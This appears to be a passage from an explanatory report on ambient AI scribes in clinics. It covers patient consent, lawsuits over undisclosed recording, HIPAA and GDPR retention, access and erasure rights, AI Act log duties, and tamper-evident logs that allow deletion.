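The longer explanation added several details at once, so the survey can't show which one put people off. The patients were also young (37 on average), mostly college-educated and responding to an online survey rather than to a doctor. In practice, far fewer people refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, of refusal rates below 0.5% when patients received standard notice through signs or a spoken explanation.

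Social pressure could explain some of that gap. One physician in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Other patients may care less about storage once they are in the exam room. Either way, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that patients understood what they were accepting.

Patients may also consent to the scribe but then withhold information. Of those surveyed, 51.5% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about illicit activity, and 35.0% said the same about mental health. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept the scribe for some topics and not others. They also recommend giving patients information before the visit and confirming consent at the start, which would give patients time to think and mean the clinician doesn't have to explain everything.

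How often clinicians should ask for consent is less settled. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* surveyed 54 patients. Of these, 24 wanted clinicians to ask every time they used ambient AI, while six were content to agree once for all future visits.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over its use of Abridge. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo learned of the recording by reading the notes from a July appointment. According to the complaint, the notes stated that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", although nobody had asked them. Sharp allegedly apologised and said the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

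The proposed class could exceed 100,000 patients. California's wiretapping law may provide $5,000 per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). One violation per patient would bring the total to $500 million, though the court has not awarded anything. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and no ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since.

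Other patients brought similar claims against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in California in April 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

Accounts of the allegedly false consent entries differ on how they were made. De Marco reports the claim that Abridge inserted the sentences automatically, whereas Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes an accusation that the clinic marked patients as consenting. Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether "patient consented to recording" came from a real exchange, a template default, a model's fabrication or a clinician pasting the same line into every note. The same is true of "no known drug allergies".

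The recording may not show whether the patient consented either. If the clinician asks before pressing record, as the law may require, the audio won't contain the answer. The vendor may have deleted the audio by the time a patient reads the note and complains. Patients may be unable to get it even while it exists. A Washington judge ruled that a patient had no right to an exam-room recording, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

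### What a consent record should contain

A clinic therefore needs a consent record that doesn't depend on the note or the audio. For a version of the example visit in which the patient's daughter is present, it could contain:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What was said | Script version 3, in English; covers audio, the vendor's name and 30-day storage |
| Who asked | Medical assistant, by name |
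| Who answered | Patient and daughter, each for themselves |
| Scope | Recording this visit: yes. Training the vendor's models: no |
| Time | Agreed at 14:03; recording began at 14:05 |
| How staff entered it | Assistant selected "agreed"; no preset answer |
| Withdrawal | None yet |

The entry form should offer "agreed", "declined" and "not asked", and the scribe should start only after someone selects "agreed". Fisher Phillips advises companies to turn off automatic consent statements, require manual confirmation and keep consent fields separate from the documentation. The note can then copy its consent line from the completed form and link to it, so that the language model never writes that line. The clinician can also repeat the question once recording starts, so that the audio provides second evidence of the patient's answer.

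The law firm Thompson Coburn suggests including information about AI recording in treatment consent documents, in addition to documenting consent at each visit, but Lawrence and colleagues would keep scribe consent separate from general treatment forms for now. Asking for the decision separately seems better, because patients should be able to refuse the scribe without appearing to refuse treatment.

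### When the patient changes their mind

At 14:12, seven minutes into the recording, the clinician says "let's go down to 2.5". The patient then asks for the scribe to be turned off, wanting to talk about having drunk more since a bereavement. The clinician turns it off, hears about the drinking and decides against the change, saying "No, stay on 5 until we've repeated the bloods."

The clinician first has to confirm that the audio has stopped uploading, not just that the screen has changed, and then ask whether the patient only wants to stop recording from now on or also wants the first seven minutes deleted. Withdrawing consent doesn't normally make the earlier recording unlawful, and McDermott notes that organisations still have to decide whether to keep it. A good default is to delete it if the patient asks, unless the clinic has a legal duty to keep it. If the vendor can't delete audio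 on request, as Sharp allegedly told Saucedo, the script should include this so that patients know before they agree.

Deleting the audio may not delete the transcript, so the clinic should ask the vendor to delete both, along with any copies, and the vendor should confirm the deletion in writing. If the patient allowed training and the vendor has already used the recording for it, removing the recording's influence from the model could be impractical. Vendors can reduce this problem by waiting some weeks before training on any recording.

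The draft note is the greatest danger here. If the scribe automatically writes it from the first seven minutes, it will include the 2.5 mg dose but omit the decision to stay on 5 mg. The dose would have a working link to the clinician's words, and an AI judge comparing the draft with the transcript would find no error. The software should stop automatic drafting when a patient withdraws consent. If the patient lets the clinician keep the first part of the recording, the draft needs a prominent warning that recording ended at 14:12.

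The clinician may still have to document what a patient says after the scribe is turned off. For example, if a patient taking apixaban mentions drinking heavily, the clinician may have to include it in the note because heavy drinking can raise the risk of bleeding on the drug. The patient might reasonably have assumed that the rest of the visit was off the record, so the clinician should explain this before the conversation continues.

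After someone withdraws consent, the consent record should show who withdrew it and when, what the patient asked for, and when the vendor confirmed deleting the audio, without repeating what the patient said. If the clinician keeps any text drafted from the deleted audio, its provenance record should state that the clinic deleted the audio at the patient's request. Otherwise, an investigator could mistake the missing recording for an attempt to hide an error.

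## HIPAA: what must be kept, disclosed and destroyed in the United States

HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers compliance paperwork, not medical records, so it does not stop a clinic from deleting a recording at a patient's request. State law, Medicare and contracts with insurers determine how long the medical record itself must be kept.

### The six-year rule

eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* sets out the rule for electronic patient data. Clinics and their vendors must keep their written security policies, along with a record of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires them to document. The six years run from a document's creation or from the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. If a clinic writes a scribe policy in 2026 and replaces it in 2030, it has to keep the old one until 2036. The Privacy Rule has its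 own six-year requirement, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, for privacy policies and for communications that must be in writing.

Neither requirement covers a visit note. HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, but providers may destroy the records as soon as state or other law allows, according to HHS's *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent's health information*. *HIPAA Records Retention* traces the confusion partly to organisations that keep everything for seven years so that staff follow one rule. Some also file signed HIPAA authorizations, which must be kept for six years, in patient charts that have a different retention period.

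State retention periods for medical records vary widely. HIPAA Journal gives five years for Nevada, ten for Georgia and eleven for hospitals in North Carolina. The Medicare regulation that requires hospitals to authenticate record entries also requires them to keep records for at least five years. Contracts for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, often specify ten, according to Accountable's *How Long to Keep Medical Records Under HIPAA*. A clinic has to meet the longest period that applies to it. These periods cover the signed note, but cover a transcript only if it counts as part of the medical record.

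### Whether audit logs fall under the six years

Recordrs, a software vendor, lists audit logs among the documents that HIPAA requires organisations to keep for six years. The argument for including them is that the Security Rule requires systems to record activity and staff to review it, so a log is the written record of a required activity.

The opposing argument depends on the word "documented". Section 164.316 covers activities that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document, whereas the audit-controls standard only requires a mechanism that records and examines activity. On this reading, a clinic must keep its logging policy and proof that somebody reviewed the logs, but it can discard the raw entries sooner. An archived HHS answer, *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule require that covered entities document all oral communications*, offers some support. It says providers need not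 document information they use or disclose for treatment, payment or operations, and most log entries record such uses and disclosures. But the answer interprets the Privacy Rule, while the logging duty is in the Security Rule.

The narrower reading fits the text better, but deleting log entries early would still be unwise. Patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures made in the previous six years, such as reports to public health authorities, and a log entry may be the only record of one. Basic entries showing who did what take up little space, so a clinic can easily keep them for six years, which satisfies both readings. Full prompts and drafts contain much more patient data, so a clinic should store them separately from the basic log and give them their own retention period.

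### What belongs in the designated record set

Patients' rights under HIPAA to see and correct their information apply to the designated record set. For a provider, eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines this set as the medical and billing records it maintains, plus any other records used "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals. Records that another organisation maintains for the provider count too, so a transcript stored on the scribe vendor's server can still be part of the set. The set is broader than the "legal medical record", hospitals' term for the official version of the chart they would produce in court.

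An artefact can therefore enter the set because of where the clinic files it or how people use it. A transcript saved in the chart is probably part of the medical record even if nobody reads it, while one left with the vendor belongs to the set only if somebody uses it to make decisions about patients. HHS applied this test to recordings in 2002. Providers don't have to record conversations or keep recordings after transcription, but recordings they keep and use for decisions may be part of the set. A health plan's tape of an advice-line call, kept only for customer service review, is not part of the set.

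| Artefact | Probably outside the set if | Probably inside the set if |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Software uses it only to produce the draft | The clinician replays it to settle the apixaban dose |
| Transcript | The vendor deletes it after drafting | The clinic files it in the chart |
| Prompt | Engineers use it only to test the product | A clinician relies on a creatinine value in it |
| Draft | A signed note replaces it before anyone acts on it | An emergency doctor treats the patient from it |
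| Confidence score | The vendor uses it to monitor performance | A low score leads the clinician to repeat a blood test |
| Provenance record | Technical staff use it only to trace faults | A pharmacist uses it to judge the allergy line |
| Signed note | Never | Always |

Every row except the last is an interpretation of the definition and could be disputed. For example, McDermott advises that patients have no right to drafts. That is probably correct for a draft that a signed note has replaced, but the access rule has no general exception for drafts. McDermott also warns that clinicians who know a recording exists may put off finishing their notes. If a colleague then has to consult the recording to treat the patient, it could become part of the designated record set.

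Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, would put clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, manage drafts and advisory content under a retention policy, and keep logs and confidence scores in technical files. His colleague James Flynn would sort artefacts by whether they "materially informed or documented" clinical decision-making. Both approaches are sensible ways to keep charts readable, but neither determines patients' rights. A confidence score in a technical file may still be part of the designated record set if a clinician acted on it, and HIPAA's phrase "in whole or in part" could cover an output that played only a minor role in a decision.

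Thompson Coburn advises organisations to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts are part of the designated record set. HIPAA already requires providers to document which record sets patients can access and to keep that document for six years. However, a policy that excludes audio is of little use if clinicians regularly replay the recordings to decide on treatment.

### Access and amendment

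If the audio from the example visit is in the set, the patient can ask for a copy. The access rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026), gives the clinic 30 days to respond, with one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing. The clinic must provide the copy in the format the patient requests if it can readily do so, so a transcript may not be enough if the patient asks for the sound file. If the clinic refuses the request, it must give the reason in writing.

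A patient's right of access lasts only as long as the information remains in the designated record set, so it doesn't stop a clinic from routinely deleting audio where that is lawful. The clinic also has to produce duplicate information only once, so it need not hand over a second copy of a laboratory result just because the scribe copied it into a prompt. But if the laboratory later corrects a creatinine result from 1.8 to 0.8 and the prompt still contains 1.8, the prompt no longer duplicates the laboratory's result.

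Suppose the patient reads "no known drug allergies" and remembers telling the clinician about a rash after penicillin. The patient can ask for an amendment, and the clinic has 60 days to grant or deny the request, according to Matt Fisher, a health care lawyer. GPO's *§ 164.526 Amendment of protected health information* (2020) lists four grounds for denial:

- another organisation created the information, unless there is reason to believe it can no longer act on the request
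- the information is outside the designated record set
- the patient has no right to inspect it
- it is already accurate and complete

The clinic could hardly use the first ground by blaming the scribe, because the vendor worked on its behalf and its own clinician signed the note. To use the last ground, the clinic would need evidence. It can ask the patient about the penicillin reaction again, since an allergy lasts beyond the visit, but without the recording it has only two people's memories of what the patient said that day.

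If the clinic accepts the request, it must identify the affected records and append the correction or link to it, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. It doesn't have to erase the original line. The clinic must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone it knows has relied on the error, or might rely on it to the patient's harm. A log of who received the note makes this much easier. If the clinic refuses the request, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must attach or link to the disputed entry.

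### Raphael v. Mantei

A dispute in Washington state tested whether a patient can get the recording itself. Gail Renee Raphael had her last visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. The Vancouver Clinic's scribe, DAX, recorded the telehealth appointment. The AMA reports that the doctor discussed failed attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist, then withdrew as her doctor at the end of the visit. Raphael asked Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction giving her the recording.

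Under *RCW 70.02.080*, part of Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act, providers normally have 15 working days to answer a patient's request for records, or up to 21 if the information is in use or unusual circumstances cause a delay. They can also reply that the information doesn't exist, so a clinic that had already deleted the audio would have nothing to hand over. The case depended on an exception in *RCW 70.02.090*, which lets providers withhold information compiled and "used solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review, or administrative purposes".

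Raphael argued that the exception did not cover the recording. The clinic replied that it used the recording only for administrative purposes. The AMA, the Washington State Medical Association and the Washington State Hospital Association supported the clinic in a joint brief. They compared ambient recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, which help a doctor write the record but are not part of it. They argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment and guides care.

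On 7 August the court ruled for the clinic. It interpreted "administrative purpose" as "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that helping doctors prepare a written record fits that meaning. The recording was therefore exempt from disclosure under the state act.

The comparison with dictation is weaker than the ruling might suggest, because a dictated note contains what the doctor chose to say about the visit, whereas an ambient recording contains the patient's own words and any decisions the doctor spoke aloud. In the example visit, "stay on 5" is a professional judgment, and the recording could be the only accurate evidence of it. A clinic whose doctors replay recordings to decide what to prescribe also might not meet the "solely" condition, because the doctors would be using the recordings for care as well as paperwork.

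The decision comes from a state trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it interprets a Washington statute. HIPAA's definition of the designated record set has no equivalent exception for administrative purposes, and a state law that gives patients less access doesn't override their HIPAA rights. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to HHS.

The ruling also concerns a patient's request for records, not discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. A recording exempt from a records request could still be evidence in a malpractice case. The AMA wants recordings protected from discovery too.

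### What the vendor may do with the data

A scribe vendor's rights and duties come from HIPAA and from its business associate agreement with the clinic. The agreement must specify how the vendor may use and disclose patient data. Foley's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* describes scribe contracts that lack a compliant agreement, don't define permitted uses, or let the vendor train models in ways that HIPAA doesn't allow.

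Training on the clinic's notes without patients' authorization requires a strong argument that the training is part of the clinic's own health care operations, which include quality improvement. Adjusting a template to stop it from inserting false allergy statements in those notes would be relatively easy to defend, but using the same notes to improve a product for other customers would be much harder.

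HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard also limits the vendor to the data a task reasonably requires. The standard doesn't apply to disclosures to a provider for treatment, so a scribe can show the clinician the full chart. But a support engineer investigating the apixaban dose may need the transcript and medication list, and doesn't need ten years of psychiatric notes.

De-identified data falls outside HIPAA, so a vendor can keep it after the contract ends unless the contract forbids this. HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the vendor removes 18 types of identifier and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. For the example report, Safe Harbor would require removing the exact date of the visit, but the patient's age could stay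 because Safe Harbor permits ages up to 89. Foley advises clinics to ask which method a vendor uses and to see the evidence. The vendor needs a business associate agreement before it can receive the identifiable data.

The agreement must require the vendor to return or destroy the identifiable data when the service ends, if feasible. Otherwise, the vendor must keep protecting the data and use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. HIPAA generally doesn't require the vendor to keep the data after the service ends, as HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* explains for cloud providers. A clinic that changes vendors without exporting its drafts, prompts and logs could therefore lose the evidence behind years of signed notes. It should agree the export format before signing the contract and test that the files open before authorising deletion.

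### Deleting the audio or keeping it

The main reason to delete recordings early is to limit how many a breach could expose. A clinician with 20 visits a day makes about 5,000 recordings in a 250-day working year. If the vendor deletes each one after 30 days, about 400 are stored at any time. Keeping them for ten years would leave 50,000 in storage, and a single breach could expose them all.

Audio also contains material that nobody intended for the record. Foley's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns that these tools can preserve side comments and incomplete thoughts, and that retained recordings can be expensive to review in an audit or lawsuit. Flynn similarly argues that excess material from other artefacts "muddies" the clinical narrative. Patients have an interest in deletion too, since a recording may include family troubles that the clinician deliberately left out of the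 note.

The argument for keeping audio is that neither a transcript nor the clinician's memory can reliably replace it when someone has to check the note. Audio produced in discovery can also help the clinic. If the clinician said "stay on 5" and the draft said 2.5, the audio would show that the software introduced the mistake, although the clinician would still have to explain why they signed the note.

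Deleting audio as soon as the clinician signs the note is too early, because patients often notice errors that clinicians miss, but only after reading the note. A reasonable default is to keep the audio for 90 days, or longer if a complaint or amendment request is pending. That would leave about 1,200 recordings per clinician in storage. For doses and allergies, the clinic could keep the relevant transcript lines for longer in the provenance record, with enough surrounding text to include a retraction. If the transcription was wrong, these lines would not preserve the speaker's words.

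Ninety days is a judgment call, and a clinic with poor security, or with a vendor that can't restrict access, would have good reason to choose a shorter period. Keeping audio to check reports may also bring it into the designated record set. Once clinicians use recordings to settle disputed doses, the clinic will find it hard to argue that patients have no right to hear them.

### When deletion has to stop

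A litigation hold is an instruction to preserve evidence that may be relevant to a lawsuit. The duty to preserve generally begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be before anyone files a claim. If the duty began only at filing, a clinic could receive a lawyer's letter and let scheduled deletion destroy the evidence before the case reached court.

Suppose the example visit took place on 1 March and the vendor deletes audio after 90 days, on 30 May. If the patient has a stroke on 10 June and nobody expected a claim before then, the clinic probably did nothing wrong by letting the recording be deleted. If instead the patient's daughter writes on 20 May threatening to sue over the apixaban dose, the clinic has ten days to stop the deletion.

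In federal court, a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence may have to remedy the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. Many malpractice cases are heard in state courts, where the rules vary.

A litigation hold on the clinic's record system doesn't automatically stop deletion at the vendor, so Foley advises clinics to make their contracts consistent with their hold procedures. The AI scribe should let staff preserve everything from one visit, including the audio, prompt, draft and log entries, without suspending deletion for other patients. If a patient withdraws consent and asks for deletion once a claim is likely, the clinic should restrict who can hear the recording and explain why it has to keep it.

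A records request can also delay deletion. In Washington State, providers must keep existing health care records while a request for copies or correction is pending, according to Health Information & the Law's *Medical Records Collection, Retention, and Access in Washington*. HIPAA lets providers withhold information compiled in reasonable anticipation of legal action, but a clinic can't use that exception just because it has put a recording on hold, since it made the recording to write a note.

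### The proposed Security Rule and where data is stored

In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule that would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with limited exceptions. Clinics would also have to obtain written verification of their vendors' technical safeguards at least once a year. As of 10 July 2026, the six-year documentation rule in section 164.316 had not changed since 2013, according to the eCFR. The existing requirements apply until a final rule takes effect. A clinic signing a long contract with a scribe vendor should include a clause requiring the vendor to meet any new requirements.

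HIPAA doesn't require patient data to stay in the United States, but some states restrict where it can be stored. Since July 2023, Florida has required providers that use certified record software to keep any patient information they store offsite within the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Texas's SB 1188, which also requires disclosure of AI used for diagnosis, has required electronic health records to be stored in the United States or its territories since January 2026. A Canadian data centre could therefore be acceptable for a Florida clinic but not for a Texas one. Clinics in either state should ask where the signed notes, audio, backups and subcontractors' copies are all stored.

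## GDPR: storage limits, erasure and logs that cannot be altered

The GDPR and HIPAA both leave minimum retention periods for medical records to other laws, but only the GDPR also limits how long a clinic may keep them. Its storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The regulation sets no specific period, so a clinic has to choose one for each artefact and be able to defend it.

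### Proving compliance with less data

Storage limitation is one of the principles in Article 5. Another is data minimisation, which requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. A third is accountability, which requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) to demonstrate that it follows the other principles. For a visit note, the controller is normally the clinic.

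These principles conflict once a scribe logs every draft and click. To prove that a clinician checked the apixaban dose, the clinic needs the draft, the edits and a record of the sources the clinician opened. All of that is extra data about the patient, and some is also about the clinician. If log entries copy the note's text, one visit could leave "no known drug allergies" in a dozen places, and the clinic would have to secure, correct and eventually delete every copy.

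The conflict shrinks if the log describes events and the clinic stores the content once, elsewhere. MedLog, the logging protocol from Noori and colleagues, does this for inputs too large to log, such as scans, by recording an identifier instead. A clinic could log identifiers for small inputs too, provided the database keeps old versions.

Data minimisation also requires the data to be adequate. A log that can't show where a figure such as 2.5 mg came from is inadequate for investigating errors.

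Patients have four rights that matter most here:

| Right | What the patient can ask for |
|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, and information about how the clinic uses it |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction or completion of inaccurate data |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example when the clinic no longer needs the data |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A freeze, during which the clinic stores the data but mostly can't use it |

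The clinic normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. Only living people have these rights, so if the patient in the example visit died of a stroke, relatives would have to rely on national law. According to NHS England, the UK's Access to Health Records Act can cover a scribe's recordings as well as its notes.

### A request for a copy of the log

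The leading ruling on access to logs is *Case C-579/21* (2023) from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually called Pankki S after the Finnish bank involved. An employee who was also a customer of the bank learned that colleagues had looked up his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, but it refused to name them.

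The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups. He could get the names of employees acting on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his data protection rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. The court added that a copy of the log may be necessary, since it shows how often staff looked at the data and lets the person check the bank's explanation.

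The ruling turned on the GDPR's general wording and not on banking law, so it should apply to a clinic too. If the patient in the example visit asked for the log, the likely result would be:

| Log content | Can the patient get it? |
|---|---|
| Dates and purposes of look-ups | Yes |
| Names of clinic staff | Only if essential, after weighing the staff's rights |
| Names of the scribe vendor and the pharmacy | Yes, as recipients of the data |
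| Draft or transcript text stored in the log | Yes |
| The vendor's own instructions to the model | Perhaps not, if they are trade secrets |
| "Draft on screen for 12 seconds" | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the entry describes the clinician's work as much as the patient's data. But the judgment refers to the "frequency and intensity" of look-ups as something a log can reveal, which would help a patient who wanted to know how carefully the clinician had read the note.

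The clinic has little reason to withhold the name of the clinician who signed the note, since the patient already has it. Withholding names matters more if the patient suspects that a neighbour who works on the reception desk has been reading the chart. The court's protection covers employees following instructions, so it would be a weak defence for someone who read the chart out of curiosity. A patient who doubts the clinic's account can also complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the names, so the clinic has to record them even if it doesn't release them.

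The CJEU also said in the ruling, drawing on an earlier case, that context is essential when data come from empty fields, where missing information itself reveals something about a person. If the scribe wrote "no known drug allergies" because nobody had mentioned allergies, a copy of that line alone could mislead the patient. The clinic may also need to disclose that the line came from a template.

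The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will give patients a second route to this information. They will have a right to see which healthcare provider or other individual accessed their electronic health data through the official access services, when, and which data. The information must stay available for at least three years after each access. The right starts in March 2029 for prescriptions and patient summaries, which include allergies, and in March 2031 for laboratory results. In the example report, it would cover the apixaban prescription and the allergy entry two years before it covered the creatinine result.

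The right of access could also become narrower. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a companion to its AI amendments, which SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* describes as a second omnibus on data and cybersecurity. One proposed change would make it easier to refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Under existing case law, a patient may request records to prepare a malpractice claim. The AI amendments adopted in July 2026 do not change the GDPR, but clinics should check the status of the companion proposal before refusing a request on this ground.

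### A request to correct the allergy line

A patient who reads the note on day 20 and remembers mentioning a rash after penicillin can ask for rectification and, while the clinic checks, for restriction. NHS England tells organisations not to do anything with restricted data, "including deleting it". If the scribe deletes audio after 30 days, the clinic has ten days to stop the deletion and preserve the best evidence of what the patient said.

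Restricting a disputed allergy entry by hiding the whole field could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin, so the record should show "allergy status disputed: possible penicillin reaction" while the clinic investigates.

If the patient is right that the note is wrong, the clinic corrects it and tells everyone who received the wrong version, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The audio needs no correction because it accurately records the conversation. NHS England applies the same reasoning to a recording in which the clinician states a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that keeps the recording doesn't have to edit it, but must mark the statement as inaccurate so that nobody relies on it or feeds it into another summary. If the clinic corrects the output and then deletes the audio and transcript, it doesn't have to do anything more.

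The log entry shouldn't change either. "14:20, scribe created a draft containing 'no known drug allergies'" is still true after the correction, because it records what the software did. The clinic should add a new entry for the correction.

### A request to delete the audio

A patient can ask for erasure when the clinic no longer needs the data, when the patient withdraws consent and the clinic has no other legal basis, when the patient successfully objects, or when the clinic had no right to the data in the first place. Article 17(3) then sets out exceptions, including processing that is necessary for:

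- a legal duty, or a task in the public interest
- public health, including certain care purposes under professional secrecy
- legal claims

The signed note is clearly a treatment record. Germany's civil code, for example, requires a practice to keep these records for ten years after treatment ends, so the practice can refuse to erase the note during that time.

Erasure requests are harder to decide for the audio recording. NHS England lists the provision of health care among the circumstances in which the right to erasure may not apply, but it also tells organisations to assess each request individually. The clinician needs the recording to check the draft before sign-off. Afterwards, it is mainly useful for settling disputes and testing the product. Those uses are legitimate reasons to keep the recording for a short period, but weak grounds for refusing a patient's request to delete it.

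The exception for legal claims depends on how likely a claim is. If the patient's daughter has threatened to sue over the apixaban dose, the clinic can keep the recording. If it were enough that any patient might sue one day, the exception would cover every recording the clinic has ever made, and storage limitation would have no effect.

Under Article 18(1)(c), patients who need a recording for a legal claim can instead require the clinic to keep it, even though the clinic no longer needs it and is about to delete it. HIPAA has no equivalent right. Under NHS England's guidance, an access request also pauses deletion, so a clinic can't let the audio be deleted on schedule while a request for it is pending.

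### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs, while the GDPR sets a maximum. RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* reproduces the Act's rule that providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. RGPD's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A clinic whose vendor holds the whole log may have little to keep, so the contract should specify who keeps which entries.

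Both articles apply unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The better reading is that keeping the log for six months complies with the GDPR, because the AI Act itself provides a purpose for keeping it, and that only a more specific rule would override the six-month minimum. One could also argue that the exception allows storage limitation to shorten this minimum. During the six months, a clinic could refuse to erase the required entries because it has a legal duty to keep them, but it needs another reason afterwards.

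The six-month minimum applies to automatically generated event logs. A clinic that cites it to justify keeping the full audio for that long would have to explain why an event log must include a recording of the conversation.

The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed these duties but did not change the six-month period. For a scribe that counts as a medical device, the duties take effect in August 2028, but one already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore stay outside the rule for as long as its vendor made only minor updates. Systems intended for public authorities, such as public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

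The six-month minimum for keeping logs may never apply in full to scribes that are medical devices. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and change the AI Act's list of regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, most high-risk duties stopped applying directly to machinery when the Omnibus moved it to a different part of that list. Moving medical devices in a similar way would probably have the same effect, so clinics that want six months of logs should ask for them in the contract.

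### How a tamper-evident log can respect erasure

In a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks every later check. A clinic can avoid the problem by keeping anything it may have to delete out of the chain:

1. The software stores the content, such as the draft, outside the chain. The log entry contains only the time, the type of event and a random reference to the content.
2. It encrypts the content with its own key, which it stores separately.
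3. It adds a keyed hash of the content to the entry, so that an investigator can later confirm that nobody has altered the content.
4. When the clinic has to erase the content, it deletes the stored copy and destroys the keys, including the ones in backups.
5. It adds an entry recording the deletion, without repeating what it deleted.

If each patient had only one key, destroying it to meet a request to delete only the audio would also destroy the drafts and any other content encrypted with it. Each artefact, or at least each group of artefacts with the same retention period, therefore needs its own key.

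The hash needs a key because a short value is easy to guess from its plain hash. If an entry contains the SHA-256 hash of an apixaban dose, anyone can hash "2.5" and "5" and see which one matches. A creatinine between 0.1 and 20.0 mg/dL has only 200 possible values to one decimal place. A ten-digit patient number has up to ten billion, which a modern graphics card can try in seconds. Whole notes are safer, unless an attacker already has all of the text except the dose.

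A salt is a random value that the software mixes in before hashing. It prevents guessing only if it stays secret, because an attacker who finds the salt in the log entry can add it to each of the 200 guesses. A keyed hash works similarly, using a secret key that the software never puts in the log.

A toy calculation shows why destroying the key works. The software multiplies the dose, in tenths of a milligram, by a secret key, divides the result by 97 and logs the remainder. With a dose of 2.5 mg and a key of 61, 25 × 61 is 1,525, so the log stores 70. While the clinic has the key, it can prove that the stored dose matches the log. Once it has destroyed both the key and the stored dose, the 70 could equally mean 5 mg with a key of 79, because 50 × 79 is 3,950, which also leaves 70. The chain still passes every check because the software calculates it from the 70, which stays in the log.

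In the toy version, somebody who wanted to cover up the error could produce the key 79 and claim that the dose had been 5 mg all along. Real schemes make it impractical to find a second key that fits.

Destroying the keys doesn't make the remaining entry anonymous. Someone with the appointment book can still link "Clinician signed note, 1 March, 14:32" to the patient. The clinic therefore needs a reason to keep the entry and a date for deleting it.

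### What regulators accept

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a tamper-evident record that many participants share without a central manager. A hospital's own hash chain is simpler, but the guidelines are the closest official treatment of the problem. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) summarises their position on each technique:

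| Technique | Position in the guidelines | Remaining doubt for a clinical log |
|---|---|---|
| Storing content outside the chain | Preferred | Times and identifiers can still point to the patient |
| Encrypting content in the chain, then destroying the key | Makes the data unreadable until someone breaks the encryption | Health data can stay sensitive for decades |
| Salted or keyed hash | Still personal data | When it stops being personal data, if ever |
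| Commitment that perfectly hides the value | Useless once the original and its secret are gone | Other details in the entry may still identify the patient |

The doubt about encryption is a good reason to follow the steps above and keep even encrypted content out of the chain. The clinic can then delete the ciphertext as well as the key, leaving nothing for a future attacker to decrypt.

Under the guidelines, controllers cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse. If data cannot be deleted from a chain, the controller must make it effectively anonymous when a person has a right to erasure, and the erasure must also cover copies that other participants hold. These requirements make Alu and Oluwadare's proposed ledger, which institutions would share, hard to justify for patient data. In some cases the guidelines allow a later entry to correct an earlier one, which suits the disputed allergy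 line.

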